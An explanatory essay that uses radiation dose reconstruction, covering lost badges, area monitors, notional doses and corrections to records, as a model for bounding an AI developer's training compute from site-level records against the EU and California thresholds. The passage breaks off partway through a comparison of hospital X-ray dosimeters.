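# Estimating an AI developer's compute use from fixed records, on the model of radiation dose reconstruction

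## Badges, area monitors and compute declarations

Dose reconstruction means estimating how much radiation a person received when no usable measurement from that person exists. Radiation workers normally wear a badge that records their exposure, but badges sometimes get lost or damaged. Specialists then use other evidence, such as instruments fixed in the workplace, colleagues' readings, and records of who worked where and for how long.

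AI regulators face a similar gap. Laws in the European Union and California attach duties to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of computing, and the company that trained the model supplies the figure for how much it used. If the company has no figure, or a regulator doubts the one it gives, other records may survive, such as lists of the chips at a site, logs of who had access to them, electricity bills and meter readings. These fixed records are tied to a site, not to a single training job. Can they provide a trustworthy upper limit on the computing a developer used when the record of the training job itself is missing?

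### Dose and the annual limits

Ionising radiation carries enough energy to damage cells, which can raise the risk of cancer later in life. The dose is the radiation a person has received, weighted for its biological effect and usually measured in millisieverts (mSv). The *Dosimetry Study Guide*, a 1999 training text from the US Department of Energy (DOE), describes two steps in the weighting. The first multiplies the energy deposited in each unit mass of tissue by a factor for the type of radiation, which gives the dose to an organ. The second multiplies that dose by a weight for how much the organ contributes to the overall health risk. The lungs have a weight of 0.12, so 10 mSv to the lungs alone counts as 1.2 mSv to the person.

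According to the British government's table of comparisons, *Ionising radiation* (2011), a chest X-ray delivers 0.014 mSv, a transatlantic flight 0.08 mSv and a CT scan of the chest 6.6 mSv. Workers at nuclear power stations received an average of 0.18 mSv from their jobs in 2010. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, a figure that the table's September 2026 update lowered from 2.7. Changes in blood cells become easy to observe at around 100 mSv, and a dose of 5,000 mSv would, within a month, kill about half the people exposed to it.

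In Britain, Schedule 3 of *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* limits an adult employee's radiation dose to 20 mSv in a calendar year. The US limit is 50 mSv a year, which is given as 5 rem, an older unit, in *Occupational dose limits for adults* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Both countries allow exceptions. For instance, a British employer can use a limit of 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year, after consulting the affected workers and notifying the regulator.

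In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to keep the dose limits for workers but drop the separate principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". The proposal would also let workers exceed certain annual limits if their employers take specified precautions and the doses stay within multi-year limits.

Under the DOE guide, natural background and medical exposure don't count against these limits, so a worker who has a chest CT uses up none of the year's allowance.

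### What the two instruments record

A badge measures the total dose one person accumulates, according to the NRC's *Dosimeter*. The main type at DOE sites contains a crystal with tiny flaws. Radiation lifts electrons in the crystal to a higher energy, and the flaws trap some of them there. After the wearing period, a technician heats the crystal, the trapped electrons drop back, and the crystal gives off light. A detector measures the light, and a calculation converts it to a dose.

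A badge of this type gives a single number for the whole period and does not show the day on which the dose arrived or the room in which the worker stood. Laboratories infer the dose by calibrating badges against known exposures, because nobody can directly measure the dose to an organ inside a living body. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns employers in *Dose monitoring, assessment and recording* that a badge sent through an X-ray mail scanner may register an incorrect dose. So even when the individual record survives, it can be wrong, and investigators sometimes need other evidence to check it.

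An area monitor stays in one place and records the radiation there, whoever is present. DOE's *Radiological Control* (2004), a standard for the department's own sites, recommends such monitors for routinely occupied areas next to radiation work. Their readings can show that doses there are negligible, which saves the employer the cost of issuing more badges. They also provide data after an emergency and help investigators when workers are worried about their exposure.

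An area monitor measures radiation in a place, so estimating a person's dose from its reading requires more information. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on protecting workers, people who usually work in controlled areas should have individual monitoring where it is appropriate, adequate and feasible. Where it is not, the employer must assess exposure from workplace measurements, the worker's locations and the time spent in each. Similarly, under the eCFR text of US regulations, an employer may use surveys or other radiation measurements to show compliance when individual results are unavailable. Countries differ in what they then enter in the worker's record, but radiation law commonly allows a fixed instrument to substitute for a personal one.

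### FLOP, chips and training runs

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Large models have billions of parameters or more, and every round of adjustment takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Models constantly do calculations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this takes a billion multiplications and roughly as many additions, or about 2 billion FLOP.

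AI chips are processors that perform very many of these operations at once. In a training run, developers link thousands of chips into a cluster and use it to train one model for weeks or months. The maker of a chip publishes its peak rate, the most FLOP per second that the chip can perform in a given number format. Real runs fall short of this rate because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak rate that a chip achieves is its utilisation.

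Suppose a chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation. It performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP each second, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour (one chip in use for one hour). A run of 10^25 FLOP would then need about 7 million chip-hours, which 10,000 such chips would supply in about 29 days.

Training compute is the total FLOP that went into training a model, and the total depends on what a rule tells the developer to count. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the deployed model, with specific exclusions. They also describe practices that make it less clear what to count, such as using one model to generate training data for another. As with dose, the legal quantity can be narrower than the physical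 one, and a meter on the building will also register the computation that the rule leaves out.

A parameter-based estimate of total compute uses details of the model, chiefly its size and the amount of data it processed, while a hardware-based estimate uses the chips, their speed and the time they ran. Only the hardware-based method can work from fixed records, because the developer normally holds the details of the model.

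### The two thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers use compute as a measure because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Erben and colleagues report that the compute of the initial training phase has become a weaker guide to capability as developers put more work into other phases, but they still regard training compute as the best measure available before a model's release.

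They also list external verification among its advantages, because a company that rents out chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing any trade secrets. For now, though, both laws rely on the developer's own declaration of the compute it used, and they differ in what a declaration must contain. Neither law provides anything like the approved dosimetry services that assess doses for the more exposed British workers.

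### Setting the two side by side

Writers on AI governance have compared AI chips with uranium and asked what an AI inspectorate could learn from the IAEA. Dose reconstruction is a less familiar model from the nuclear field. Comparing it with compute estimation is an exercise in method and does not describe any existing regulatory practice. The table pairs the main elements. A run-level log is the record that a developer's software keeps of one training run, and a cluster meter is any instrument that measures the activity or power draw of a whole cluster.

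| Radiation protection | AI compute | Where the pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Developer | The employer arranges the worker's monitoring; the developer keeps its own log |
| Dose, in mSv | Training compute, in FLOP | A dose builds up in one body; a training run can spread over several sites |
| Annual dose limit: 20 mSv (Britain), 50 mSv (US) | Threshold: 10^25 FLOP (EU), 10^26 FLOP (California) | The limit is a legal maximum for each year; the threshold triggers duties and applies to a model, with no yearly reset |
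| Badge | Run-level log | A badge gives one total for a person; a log can show when and on which chips the work took place |
| Area monitor | Cluster meter | An area monitor measures radiation itself; a power meter measures electricity, from which an investigator must infer the computing |

The last row is the loosest fit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of the companies that rent out computing power, notes that the same chips could be used for one large training run, several small ones, or answering users with a finished model. A power reading alone gives even less information about purpose. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study has measured how often a power-based method would raise a false alarm.

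In another respect, compute is easier to bound than radiation dose. An operation that a chip performs for one training run cannot also count toward another, so all the work done at a site cannot add up to more than its chips could deliver. An area monitor's reading sets no such limit on workers' combined exposure, because two workers standing side by side can each receive the full dose it records.

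The row on limits and thresholds needs the most care, because a dose limit and a compute threshold work differently. Exceeding a dose limit is an offence in Britain, and HSE requires an employer who suspects an overexposure to report it and send the worker to a doctor unless an investigation shows beyond reasonable doubt that it did not occur. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a compute threshold as a "regulatory trigger", used to pick out the models that deserve closer attention. Passing 10^25 FLOP breaks no law, but the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Failing to do these things may be a breach.

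The closer counterpart to this in radiation law is the rule on "classified persons", rather than the 20 mSv limit. A British employer must classify an employee who is likely to receive more than 6 mSv in a year. Classification leads to medical surveillance and formal dose records, and it implies no wrongdoing. It depends on a forecast, as would the notification that Erben and colleagues propose, which developers would give the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, before the run uses them. In either case, an estimate that is too high would lead to unnecessary supervision, which is a smaller harm than a false finding that someone broke the law.

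A reconstruction can aim at a best estimate, the value thought most likely, or at an upper bound, a value that the true quantity cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. An upper bound is more useful when the individual record is missing, but it can only show that compute use was below a threshold. If fixed records show that a developer could not have used more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total across all sites, a regulator can conclude that its model is below the EU threshold without seeing any training logs. If the records allow for as much as 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the model may be above or below the threshold.

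## What is entered in the record when a badge is lost

Badges go missing often enough that employers have a routine for it. Britain's largest dosimetry service issues about 551,000 a year, including those for eyes and fingers, and its customers lose or damage 10,000 to 18,000 of them, or about 2% to 3%, according to the UK Health Security Agency's procurement notice *PDS Dosemeters* (2022). A badge is usually worn for one month, or perhaps three where doses are very low, so losing one typically leaves a gap of that length in the worker's record, and someone has to decide what to enter there.

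### From the missing badge to the entry

The Ministry of Defence's *Dosimetry and Personal Dose Records, Including Medical Surveillance of Classified Persons* (2020) requires staff to report a lost badge to the person who coordinates the badges, and requires the commanding officer to investigate whenever the record needs an estimated dose. The Health and Safety Executive's *Work with ionising radiation* (2018) requires British employers in general to notify their approved dosimetry service as soon as they learn of the loss, and recommends that they consult a radiation protection adviser about the investigation.

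The worker also needs a spare badge, because the gap in the record grows with every day of unmonitored work. George Chabot, a former university radiation safety officer, discussed lost badges in a 2020 answer for the Health Physics Society, a US professional body. He preferred to issue a spare as soon as the worker noticed the loss, and to declare the original lost if it had not turned up by the usual processing date. Some badge suppliers wait 90 days after the last day of wear before declaring a badge lost, which Chabot thought was too long for an employer who needs a current record.

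The next step is an interview. The instructions with Troxler's *Dose Estimate Form* (2008), from a US badge supplier, tell the employer to ask when and how the worker lost the badge. The employer then asks about the entire monitoring period: the tasks, places, type and strength of each radiation source, and date and length of each exposure. The questions have to go back to the start of the period because a worker who loses a badge on the last day of the month loses the whole month's reading.

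The record of a lost badge can be brief. On Stanford Environmental Health & Safety's *Lost/Damaged Dosimeter Form* (2026), the worker gives the wearing period, the date of the loss and an account of what happened, for example that the badge was crushed, soaked or put through an airport X-ray machine. The worker then states whether they did more, less or about the usual amount of radiation work in that period, and describes any unusual work. A health physicist adds a dose estimate and explains it.

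At the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a worker who loses a badge signs a *Report on Missing Personnel Radiation Monitoring Badge*, which includes a statement that he or she has made a considerable effort to find the badge. The worker also describes the radiation work done on the days the badge was worn and estimates the dose. People cannot sense radiation at these levels, so the estimate can only be based on what the worker knows about the job.

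The employer then gathers substitute evidence. The easy cases are those in which the worker was also wearing a second dosimeter or a device with a direct display, as the Health and Safety Executive points out. Otherwise, Troxler suggests three sources:

- the badge readings of co-workers who did similar work;
- dose rates in the work area, measured or calculated, multiplied by the time the worker spent there;
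- the worker's own readings from earlier periods, if they follow a consistent pattern and the work was similar.

In an answer for the Health Physics Society, Chabot adds that an employer can sometimes scale up the reading from a spare badge to cover the whole period. If the spare recorded 0.06 mSv over the last 10 of 20 working days, the estimate for the full period would be 0.12 mSv, provided the work was much the same in both halves. When using a worker's past readings, Chabot would normally average them over several months. For a worker who has occasionally had high doses, he suggests that the highest recent reading might be a better choice.

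If a lost badge turns up, its reading may be misleading, since it could have spent two weeks in a drawer beside a radioactive source. Chabot did not think a badge missing for over a month was worth processing unless the employer could confidently establish where it had been and that nothing there had significantly affected it. People have also exposed badges on purpose. With some types of badge, the laboratory can produce an image during the readout, and a badge exposed to a single fixed source may show a sharper image than one worn by a worker moving around.

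Finally, the employer enters a dose and marks it as an estimate. With Troxler's form, the worker and the radiation safety officer both sign, the employer keeps the original, and the supplier's exposure report shows that the customer estimated the dose.

In Britain, when a classified person (one of the more exposed workers) loses a badge, regulation 23 of the 2017 regulations, *Estimated and notional doses and special entries*, requires the employer to investigate. If the evidence is adequate, the employer must send a summary of it to the approved dosimetry service, which enters the dose and labels it as estimated. The employer must also take reasonable steps to tell the worker about the entry and must supply a copy of the summary on request.

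### Which evidence comes first

If a badge was lost last month, the employer can usually ask the people involved. Estimating a missing dose is harder in the US government's compensation programme for people who developed cancer after working at nuclear weapons sites, some of which date from the Manhattan Project. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) reconstructs their doses, and the Department of Labor uses the results to calculate the probability that radiation caused the cancer.

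The programme's methods appear in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Methods for Conducting Dose Reconstruction Under the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation* (42 CFR Part 82, 2002). The basic principle is to describe the radiation in the workplace and then "place each worker in time and space" within it. Section 82.2 sets out an order of evidence.

The worker's own monitoring data have the highest priority if they are complete and adequate. Where readings are missing, section 82.16 allows NIOSH to interpolate from readings close to the gap. If a worker's badge recorded 0.20 mSv in March and 0.30 mSv in May, a simple interpolation would give 0.25 mSv for April. This assumes that nothing unusual happened in April, so the interviewer needs to ask about unusual work. NIOSH can also fill gaps with readings from other workers who did similar tasks.

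If individual data are unavailable or inadequate, NIOSH can use data on groups of workers with comparable activities, or area monitoring. Under section 82.17, NIOSH can use co-worker data only if it determines that the co-workers had "a common relationship to the radiation environment". The rule lists co-worker data first but does not explicitly rank it above area monitoring.

If neither kind of monitoring is adequate, NIOSH can build a model from the source and the process. For radioactive material that workers may have inhaled or swallowed, the model includes the material's quantity, composition, chemical form and particle size, how well the equipment contained it, and how likely it was to disperse. The result depends heavily on how well the surviving documents describe what went on in the building.

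What claimants tell NIOSH also counts as evidence. The agency must accept it if it is reasonable, has substantial support and is not refuted by other evidence. NIOSH looks for that support in site records, medical records, union documents and co-workers' accounts.

Under section 82.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, NIOSH can also compare a worker's individual readings with area monitoring data, among other things, to judge whether the readings are complete and adequate. A regulator who doubts an AI developer's declaration would want to use fixed records in much the same way, to check the declared figure.

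Area monitors are seldom the first choice for replacing a lost reading, mainly because they stay in one place. A co-worker's badge has moved around the workplace with someone doing a similar job, so its reading already reflects how long such a person spends in each place. With an area monitor, the investigator has to establish that separately. In *Technical Recommendations for Monitoring Individuals Occupationally Exposed to External Radiation*, written for the European Commission, Garcia-Alves, Ambrosi and colleagues (2009) warn that in many jobs it is impossible to estimate doses accurately enough from people's working habits and surroundings alone. They say that if an employer does assess doses from routine workplace monitoring, the monitoring should be continuous and represent all the working areas.

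An area monitor is equally sensitive to radiation from every direction, whereas the wearer's body partly shields a badge on the chest. When radiation arrives from all sides, the area reading can be significantly higher than the badge reading would have been. Assuming that the worker spent every hour in the most radioactive spot would overstate the dose further, and Garcia-Alves and colleagues recommend realistic estimates of the time spent in each place.

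Co-worker data work best when people do very similar jobs and have similar dose histories, as Chabot noted, and they can miss a task that only one person performed. Perhaps for this reason, the European recommendations do not prescribe a fixed order for using the alternatives. For a worker who was not wearing a badge, they list area results (combined with data on the worker's whereabouts), the worker's earlier readings, other workers' badges and, if necessary, numerical methods.

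### Best estimates and notional doses

When the investigation does not produce enough evidence for an estimate, some regimes require a deliberately pessimistic figure, but many do not. Regimes also differ on whether such a figure belongs in the worker's record.

In Britain, if there is too little information to estimate the missing dose, regulation 23 requires the employer to have a notional dose entered in the record. This equals the annual dose limit multiplied by the fraction of the year that is missing. With a limit of 20 mSv, one missing month adds 20/12, or about 1.7 mSv, and three months add 5 mSv. The dosimetry service must label the entry as notional. The Health and Safety Executive tells employers to use a notional dose only "as a last resort", so they should enter this pessimistic figure only after trying and failing to make a realistic estimate.

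Most workers would have received far less than 1.7 mSv in a month. Even a worker on course for 6 mSv a year, the threshold for classification, receives only 0.5 mSv a month.

A notional dose is the dose a worker would receive at a steady rate that reached the limit at the end of the year, so it is not an upper bound on the actual dose. A worker who received 10 mSv in an undetected accident could still have 1.7 mSv entered in the record. Similarly, if a rule filled a gap in a developer's logs with a set fraction of 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would have a number to record but no assurance that the developer had used less.

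US guidance for a related situation calls for the most likely value. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Monitoring Criteria and Methods to Calculate Occupational Radiation Doses* (Regulatory Guide 8.34, 2022) covers workers who move to a more exposed job partway through the year. If a worker's dose is now likely to exceed 10% of the annual limit, the employer must begin monitoring and should estimate the dose received before monitoring began. This should be a "best estimate" of the actual dose, based on radiation surveys of the work location, results for people in similar work, or other methods. The guide does not specifically address lost badges. Employers may use other methods if they can justify them.

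When a new employee arrives without records from earlier in the year, US law requires a pessimistic assumption but keeps it out of the dose record. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of prior occupational dose*, the employer notes which periods lack data, then reduces the worker's allowance for the current year by 12.5 mSv for each missing quarter in which the worker could have been exposed. Someone who starts on 1 July with no records for the first half of the year therefore has an allowance of 50 − (2 × 12.5) = 25 mSv until the records arrive. Like Britain's assumption, this one treats a missing quarter as a quarter of the annual limit.

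Until the NRC revised its rules in 1991, employers had to assume that a worker's dose in an undocumented period was at the limit. Several commenters on the draft revision objected to recording "fictitious" doses, and some pointed out that the practice could distort studies of radiation's health effects. If such entries doubled the recorded dose of a group of workers, the number of cancers in the group would not change, so each millisievert would appear half as dangerous as it was. An assumption meant to protect workers could thus lead researchers to underestimate the risk. The NRC changed the rule so that the assumed dose limits what the worker may receive for the rest of the year but never enters the permanent record.

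Garcia-Alves and colleagues similarly say that notional doses should be avoided in the data that European countries share for studies of occupational exposure. They acknowledge, though, that the records reaching national dose registers may already contain such doses, and that some registers assign them.

UAB's form combines the two approaches. The worker acknowledges that the university will assign either a best estimate from previous exposures or a maximum based on the allowable limit. The maximum applies only if there is reason to believe the worker may have received such a dose. The worker also accepts that the assigned dose could lead to a temporary restriction on radiation work. In the US compensation programme, by contrast, a higher dose helps the claimant. NIOSH includes a range of uncertainty in its estimates to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, and it can use worst-case assumptions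 to settle some claims.

These differences largely follow from what the dose estimate is for. A deliberately high estimate makes sense for deciding how much more radiation a worker may safely receive this year, because if it is wrong, the result is some lost work. It is a poor basis for research, which needs errors that are not all in the same direction.

### Correcting an entry later

An estimate can also replace a reading from a badge that was not lost. An employer may discover that a worker did not wear the badge for some of the work, or that a batch of badges was exposed to radiation in the post. If the employer has reasonable cause to believe that the true dose was "much greater or much less" than the recorded one, regulation 23 requires an investigation. If the investigation confirms the suspicion and yields enough information for an estimate, the dosimetry service replaces the old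 figure and marks the new one as a "special entry".

The Health and Safety Executive defines how large the difference must be:

| Recorded dose | Minimum difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mSv or less | 1 mSv | Recorded 0.4 mSv; true dose 1.4 mSv or more |
| More than 1 mSv but below the limit | A factor of 2 | Recorded 3 mSv; true dose at most 1.5 mSv or at least 6 mSv |
| Above the limit | A factor of 1.5 | Recorded 24 mSv; true dose at most 16 mSv or at least 36 mSv |

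Smaller discrepancies generally stay in the record, although an employer may have grounds to act when an error affects several consecutive entries. The evidence must be good enough to reliably reconstruct the conditions in which the worker was exposed. An employer cannot use this procedure to replace a doubtful reading with a notional dose, because a special entry requires an actual estimate. The wording does seem to allow an employer to have a notional dose replaced with an estimate, for example if good evidence later showed that a worker with a notional dose of 1.7 mSv had received only 0.2 mSv.

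The duty to investigate and correct the record ends 12 months after the original entry for a worker subject only to the annual dose limit, and after five years in other cases, such as a worker whose limit covers five years. The employer must write a report of the investigation and keep a copy for two years.

The employer must notify the worker of a special entry, and the worker then has three months to ask the regulator for a review. The regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation for people who work wholly or mainly on nuclear premises, and the Health and Safety Executive for everyone else. If the regulator concludes that the investigation was inadequate or did not establish a reasonable estimate, it can order the employer to have the original entry restored.

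The strictest safeguard applies once a worker's recorded total for the calendar year reaches 20 mSv, or the recorded dose to a part of the body, such as the skin, exceeds its own limit. The employer then needs the regulator's consent before replacing any entry with an estimate. At these levels a downward correction could remove the evidence that the employer had broken the law, and the employer carries out the investigation. Some US states have similar safeguards. In Texas, according to Troxler, nobody may reduce or delete a recorded dose without written permission from the licensing agency, while raising a dose or filling a gap with an estimate generally needs no approval.

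## Turning an area monitor's reading into a worker's dose

To turn an area monitor's reading into an estimate of a worker's dose, an investigator adds up the dose from each place where the worker spent time:

dose = sum over all places of (reading − background) × hours present × position correction

The reading and the background are dose rates, usually in microsieverts per hour (µSv/h). A microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert. The position correction is the dose rate where the worker stood divided by the net dose rate at the monitor, so it equals 4 if the first rate was four times the second.

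Troxler's shorter method multiplies a dose rate by the time of exposure. It needs no position correction, but only because it assumes that someone measured or calculated the dose rate at the worker's location.

### Where the numbers come from

If the monitor logs the dose rate continuously, the investigator can pick out the hours when the worker was present. A passive dosimeter fixed to a wall gives only a total, which includes nights and weekends. Dividing that total by all the hours in the month gives the right rate if the source is radioactive material that stays in the open all month. If the source is an X-ray machine that runs only during working hours, the investigator has to divide by its hours of operation, because dividing by all the hours in the month would give a rate that is much too low.

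The background reading should come from a similar instrument away from the source. In *Dosimetry assessment for mobile c-arm*, Alvarez, Milani and colleagues (2022) fixed dosimeters to two mobile X-ray machines in a Brazilian hospital and kept a control dosimeter outside the operating room so they could subtract its reading. Some of the background can come from the instrument itself. In *Wearing more than one dosemeter*, Burgess, Collison and Morris report that personal dosimeters with a Geiger-Müller detector record about 2 µSv a day from natural radioactivity in the detector. That is about 0.06 mSv a month, which matters when the true dose is low.

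The hours a worker spent in an area come from access logs, work permits and interviews. An access log typically shows when someone entered and left, and a permit shows the task, but neither is likely to show how much of that time the worker spent close to the source. Without the hours, a reading describes the room but can't be assigned to a particular worker, much as a site's total computing can't be attributed to a single developer until someone works out who used it.

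The US government has had to make such estimates for military personnel who took part in nuclear weapons tests. Under the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's published rules, analysts relate each unit's locations and movements to the areas of radiation. Where no badge records exist, they can use radiation measurements made at the time of the test. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Dose Reconstruction Program* (2003) found weaknesses in the information about where people were. Forward units were sometimes unsure how far they were from the detonation. The program also relied on generic estimates of shielding and time spent indoors, yet some men on ships said they had slept on deck, unshielded, because of the heat. For men on Pacific islands, the program assumed 50% shielding, which, according to the review, may have been too high for those who lived in tents. If a tent gave no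 protection, the true dose inside it would have been twice the estimate.

The best source for the position correction is a survey, in which someone carries an instrument around the workplace and notes the dose rate at each point. Garcia-Alves and colleagues recommend a comprehensive survey whenever a new installation comes into service or an existing one changes substantially. At a minimum, they say, an employer should know the location, type and size of the sources, the amount of shielding and scattering material, and the dose rates. US employers must carry out surveys that are reasonable in the circumstances, but the regulations listed by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission require them to keep the records for only three years, so the survey for an older gap may no longer exist.

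Without a survey, the investigator can calculate the dose rate from the strength of the source, corrected for radioactive decay, or can scale the monitor's reading by distance using the inverse-square law. Radiation from a small source spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the dose rate. The law holds well if the source is small compared with the distances involved and nothing absorbs or scatters much of the radiation on the way.

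### A worked example

In this invented example, a monitor 3 m from a small radioactive source reads 8 µSv/h above background throughout the month. A worker who lost their badge spent 40 hours at a bench 1.5 m from the source and the other 120 working hours in an office where the source added no dose.

The worker was at half the monitor's distance, so the position correction is (3 ÷ 1.5)² = 4, and the dose rate at the bench was 32 µSv/h. The office adds zero to the sum. Different assumptions give the following results:

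| Hours assumed at the bench | Correction for distance | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 8 × 40 | 0.32 mSv |
| 40 | 4 | 8 × 4 × 40 | 1.28 mSv |
| 160 | None | 8 × 160 | 1.28 mSv |
| 160 | 4 | 8 × 4 × 160 | 5.12 mSv |

If the distances and hours are right, the best estimate is 1.28 mSv. The monitor's unadjusted reading is a quarter of that. Britain's monthly notional dose, about 1.7 mSv, is five times the unadjusted reading, a little above the best estimate, and a third of the figure for a full month at the bench. The notional dose does not depend on the source, so it would be the same even if the bench had been ten times as radioactive.

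The estimate rises from 0.32 to 5.12 mSv because the distance correction and the assumption that the worker never left the bench each multiply it by four. The distance correction makes the estimate more accurate. The assumption about hours is deliberately pessimistic, and only that assumption takes the estimate past the notional dose.

The estimate in the third row of the table has no safety margin, because the exaggerated hours only make up for the missing distance correction. An employer could easily arrive at it, and think it safely high, by assuming that the worker was there all month and multiplying that time by the monitor's reading. If the worker had stood 1 m from the source, the correction would have been 9 and the true dose 2.88 mSv, more than twice the estimate. An unadjusted area reading can therefore understate the dose even when the investigator combines it with the longest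 possible working hours.

The direction of the error depends on whether the monitor or the worker was closer to the source. If the monitor were 1.5 m from the source and the worker 3 m, the correction factor would be one quarter, and the raw reading would be four times the worker's dose.

Mistakes about distance also matter more than mistakes about time. If the worker's hours were 20% lower or higher, the estimate would be 1.02 or 1.54 mSv. If the distance from the source were 20% shorter, at 1.2 m, the estimate would be 2.0 mSv, and if it were 20% longer, at 1.8 m, the estimate would be 0.89 mSv. Workers may remember fairly well how many days they worked at a bench but not whether they leaned over it.

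### When the monitor and the worker receive different radiation

The example assumes one small source, open air and a constant dose rate. Real workplaces differ in several ways, so correcting for distance alone gives the wrong dose.

Close to a source, the dose rate can change sharply within the width of a body. In *Personal Dosimetry Using Monte-Carlo Simulations for Occupational Dose Monitoring in Interventional Radiology* (Almén, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), two dosimeters worn by one doctor during a single procedure recorded 7.5 µSv and 30 µSv. *An Evaluation of the Organ Dose Received by Cardiologists* cites research in which a dosimeter at the eyebrow could understate the dose to the lens of the eye by as much as 45%. Since a few centimetres can matter this much, a reading taken across the room needs a carefully established correction before it can be used to estimate a worker's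 dose.

A monitor can also give a wrong dose rate for its own position if it is too close to a small source. Laboratories calibrate monitors by irradiating the whole detector evenly, but a source right next to the detector irradiates some parts more than others. As a rule of thumb, Garcia-Alves and colleagues suggest a distance of at least three times the combined size of the source and the detector. For a source and a detector of 10 cm each, that means at least 60 cm.

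Narrow beams are harder to correct for. Shield walls need openings, and radiation can stream through them. A monitor just outside such a beam will not register the dose to a worker standing in it. If the monitor is in the beam, it will overstate the dose to everyone who stays out of it. The inverse-square law only accounts for distance, so it can't correct these errors, which depend on direction.

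Objects and people that shield only the monitor or only the worker cause similar errors. Lead blankets and waist-high walls can do either, and a colleague who stands in front of the monitor will lower its reading without lowering the worker's dose. The main source may also not be where the investigator expects it. Burgess and colleagues describe a worker who operated a machine that stripped the casing from nuclear fuel, but whose exposure came mostly from behind. Radiation had escaped through the thin roof of the shielded cell and through the openings for remote handling equipment, then scattered off the wall at the worker's back. A calculation based on the distance to the machine would have used the wrong source and distance.

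Moving the source can change the correction as well as the reading. Suppose in the invented example someone moved the source and the workbench halfway through the month, leaving the source 6 m from the monitor but still 1.5 m from the worker. The monitor's reading would fall to 2 µSv/h, while the dose rate at the bench would stay at 32 µSv/h. An investigator who kept the old correction of 4 would estimate only 8 µSv/h at the bench and might conclude that conditions had improved.

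For this reason, Garcia-Alves and colleagues base the frequency of workplace monitoring on how the radiation is expected to change. Occasional checks are enough where the shielding and the process stay the same. Where changes are likely to be slow or mild, checks at fixed points will usually give enough warning. Where radiation may rise quickly and unpredictably to serious levels, workers need an alarm in addition to their badges.

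Some electronic instruments can greatly under-read radiation that arrives in short bursts. Many X-ray machines and accelerators emit pulses lasting millionths of a second. A Geiger-Müller tube needs time to recover after each count, so it registers at most one count per pulse, however intense the pulse is. Burgess and colleagues give the example of a machine that produces 400 pulses a second. With a typical sensitive tube, the display becomes unreliable above about 150 µSv/h and cannot rise beyond 460 µSv/h. The true dose rate in the main beam could be several sieverts per hour, and even 1 Sv/h is more than 2,000 times the instrument's maximum reading. Passive dosimeters generally cope well with pulses, so a badge and an electronic monitor could give very different results for this reason alone.

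Detectors also miss radiation they are insensitive to. Older Geiger-Müller designs respond poorly to X-rays and gamma rays with energies below about 50 kiloelectronvolts (keV). The X-rays in rooms where doctors operate under X-ray guidance range from 20 to 150 keV, according to Garcia-Alves and colleagues, so such a detector would miss some of them. In places with both beta and gamma radiation, a small change in how people work can alter the balance between the two, and the employer may need two types of instrument. Neutrons usually require their own detector. Multiplying the reading by a position correction cannot account for radiation the detector missed.

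Even a perfect measurement at the worker's exact position gives the dose at a point in space, which can exceed the dose to the worker's body because the body partly shields itself. Protective clothing widens the gap. Ortiz López, Dauer and colleagues (2018), in *Occupational radiological protection in interventional procedures*, guidance from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, say that a lead apron typically lets through between 0.5% and 5% of the X-rays used in hospitals. The apron leaves the head, arms and lower legs exposed.

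Hospitals often handle this by giving a doctor two badges, one under the apron and one outside it at the collar. Miller, Vano and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Protection in Interventional Radiology*, note that a weighted average of the two estimates whole-body exposure better than one badge does. Somebody asked the Health Physics Society whether two area dosimeters, one behind an apron, could imitate this arrangement. The expert who replied thought area dosimeters could be used to estimate the whole-body dose where they stood. The investigator would still have to correct for the difference between that location and the worker's.

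### Fixed and worn dosimeters in X-ray rooms

Hospital X-ray rooms are a good place to test the method, because staff work close to the patient while the machine is running, and the patient's body scatters X-rays around the room. The machine is usually a C-arm, a curved frame with an X-ray tube at one end and a detector at the other. Ortiz López and colleagues suggest that a dosimeter near the patient, for example on the C-arm, could help estimate doses when staff have not worn their own dosimeters. In an international survey, only 76% of cardiologists who carry out X-ray-guided procedures said they always wore their dosimeters, and the true share may be lower because the figure is self-reported.

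*Occupational and patient doses for interventional radiology integrated into a dose management system* (Vano, Fernandez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) compares fixed and worn dosimeters in five rooms at a Madrid hospital. Each room had one electronic dosimeter fixed to the C-arm, and staff wore others on the chest, outside the apron. The dosimeters sent their readings to a central system, which matched them to individual procedures. The 2021 data were complete for both patients and staff in 3,043 procedures. The table gives the median reading per procedure, and its last column is the fixed median divided by the worn median.

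| Room | Fixed to the C-arm | Worn by doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology 3 | 640.5 µSv | 11.7 µSv | 55 |
| Cardiology 4 | 525.1 µSv | 12.1 µSv | 43 |
| Cardiology 5 | 595.3 µSv | 9.9 µSv | 60 |
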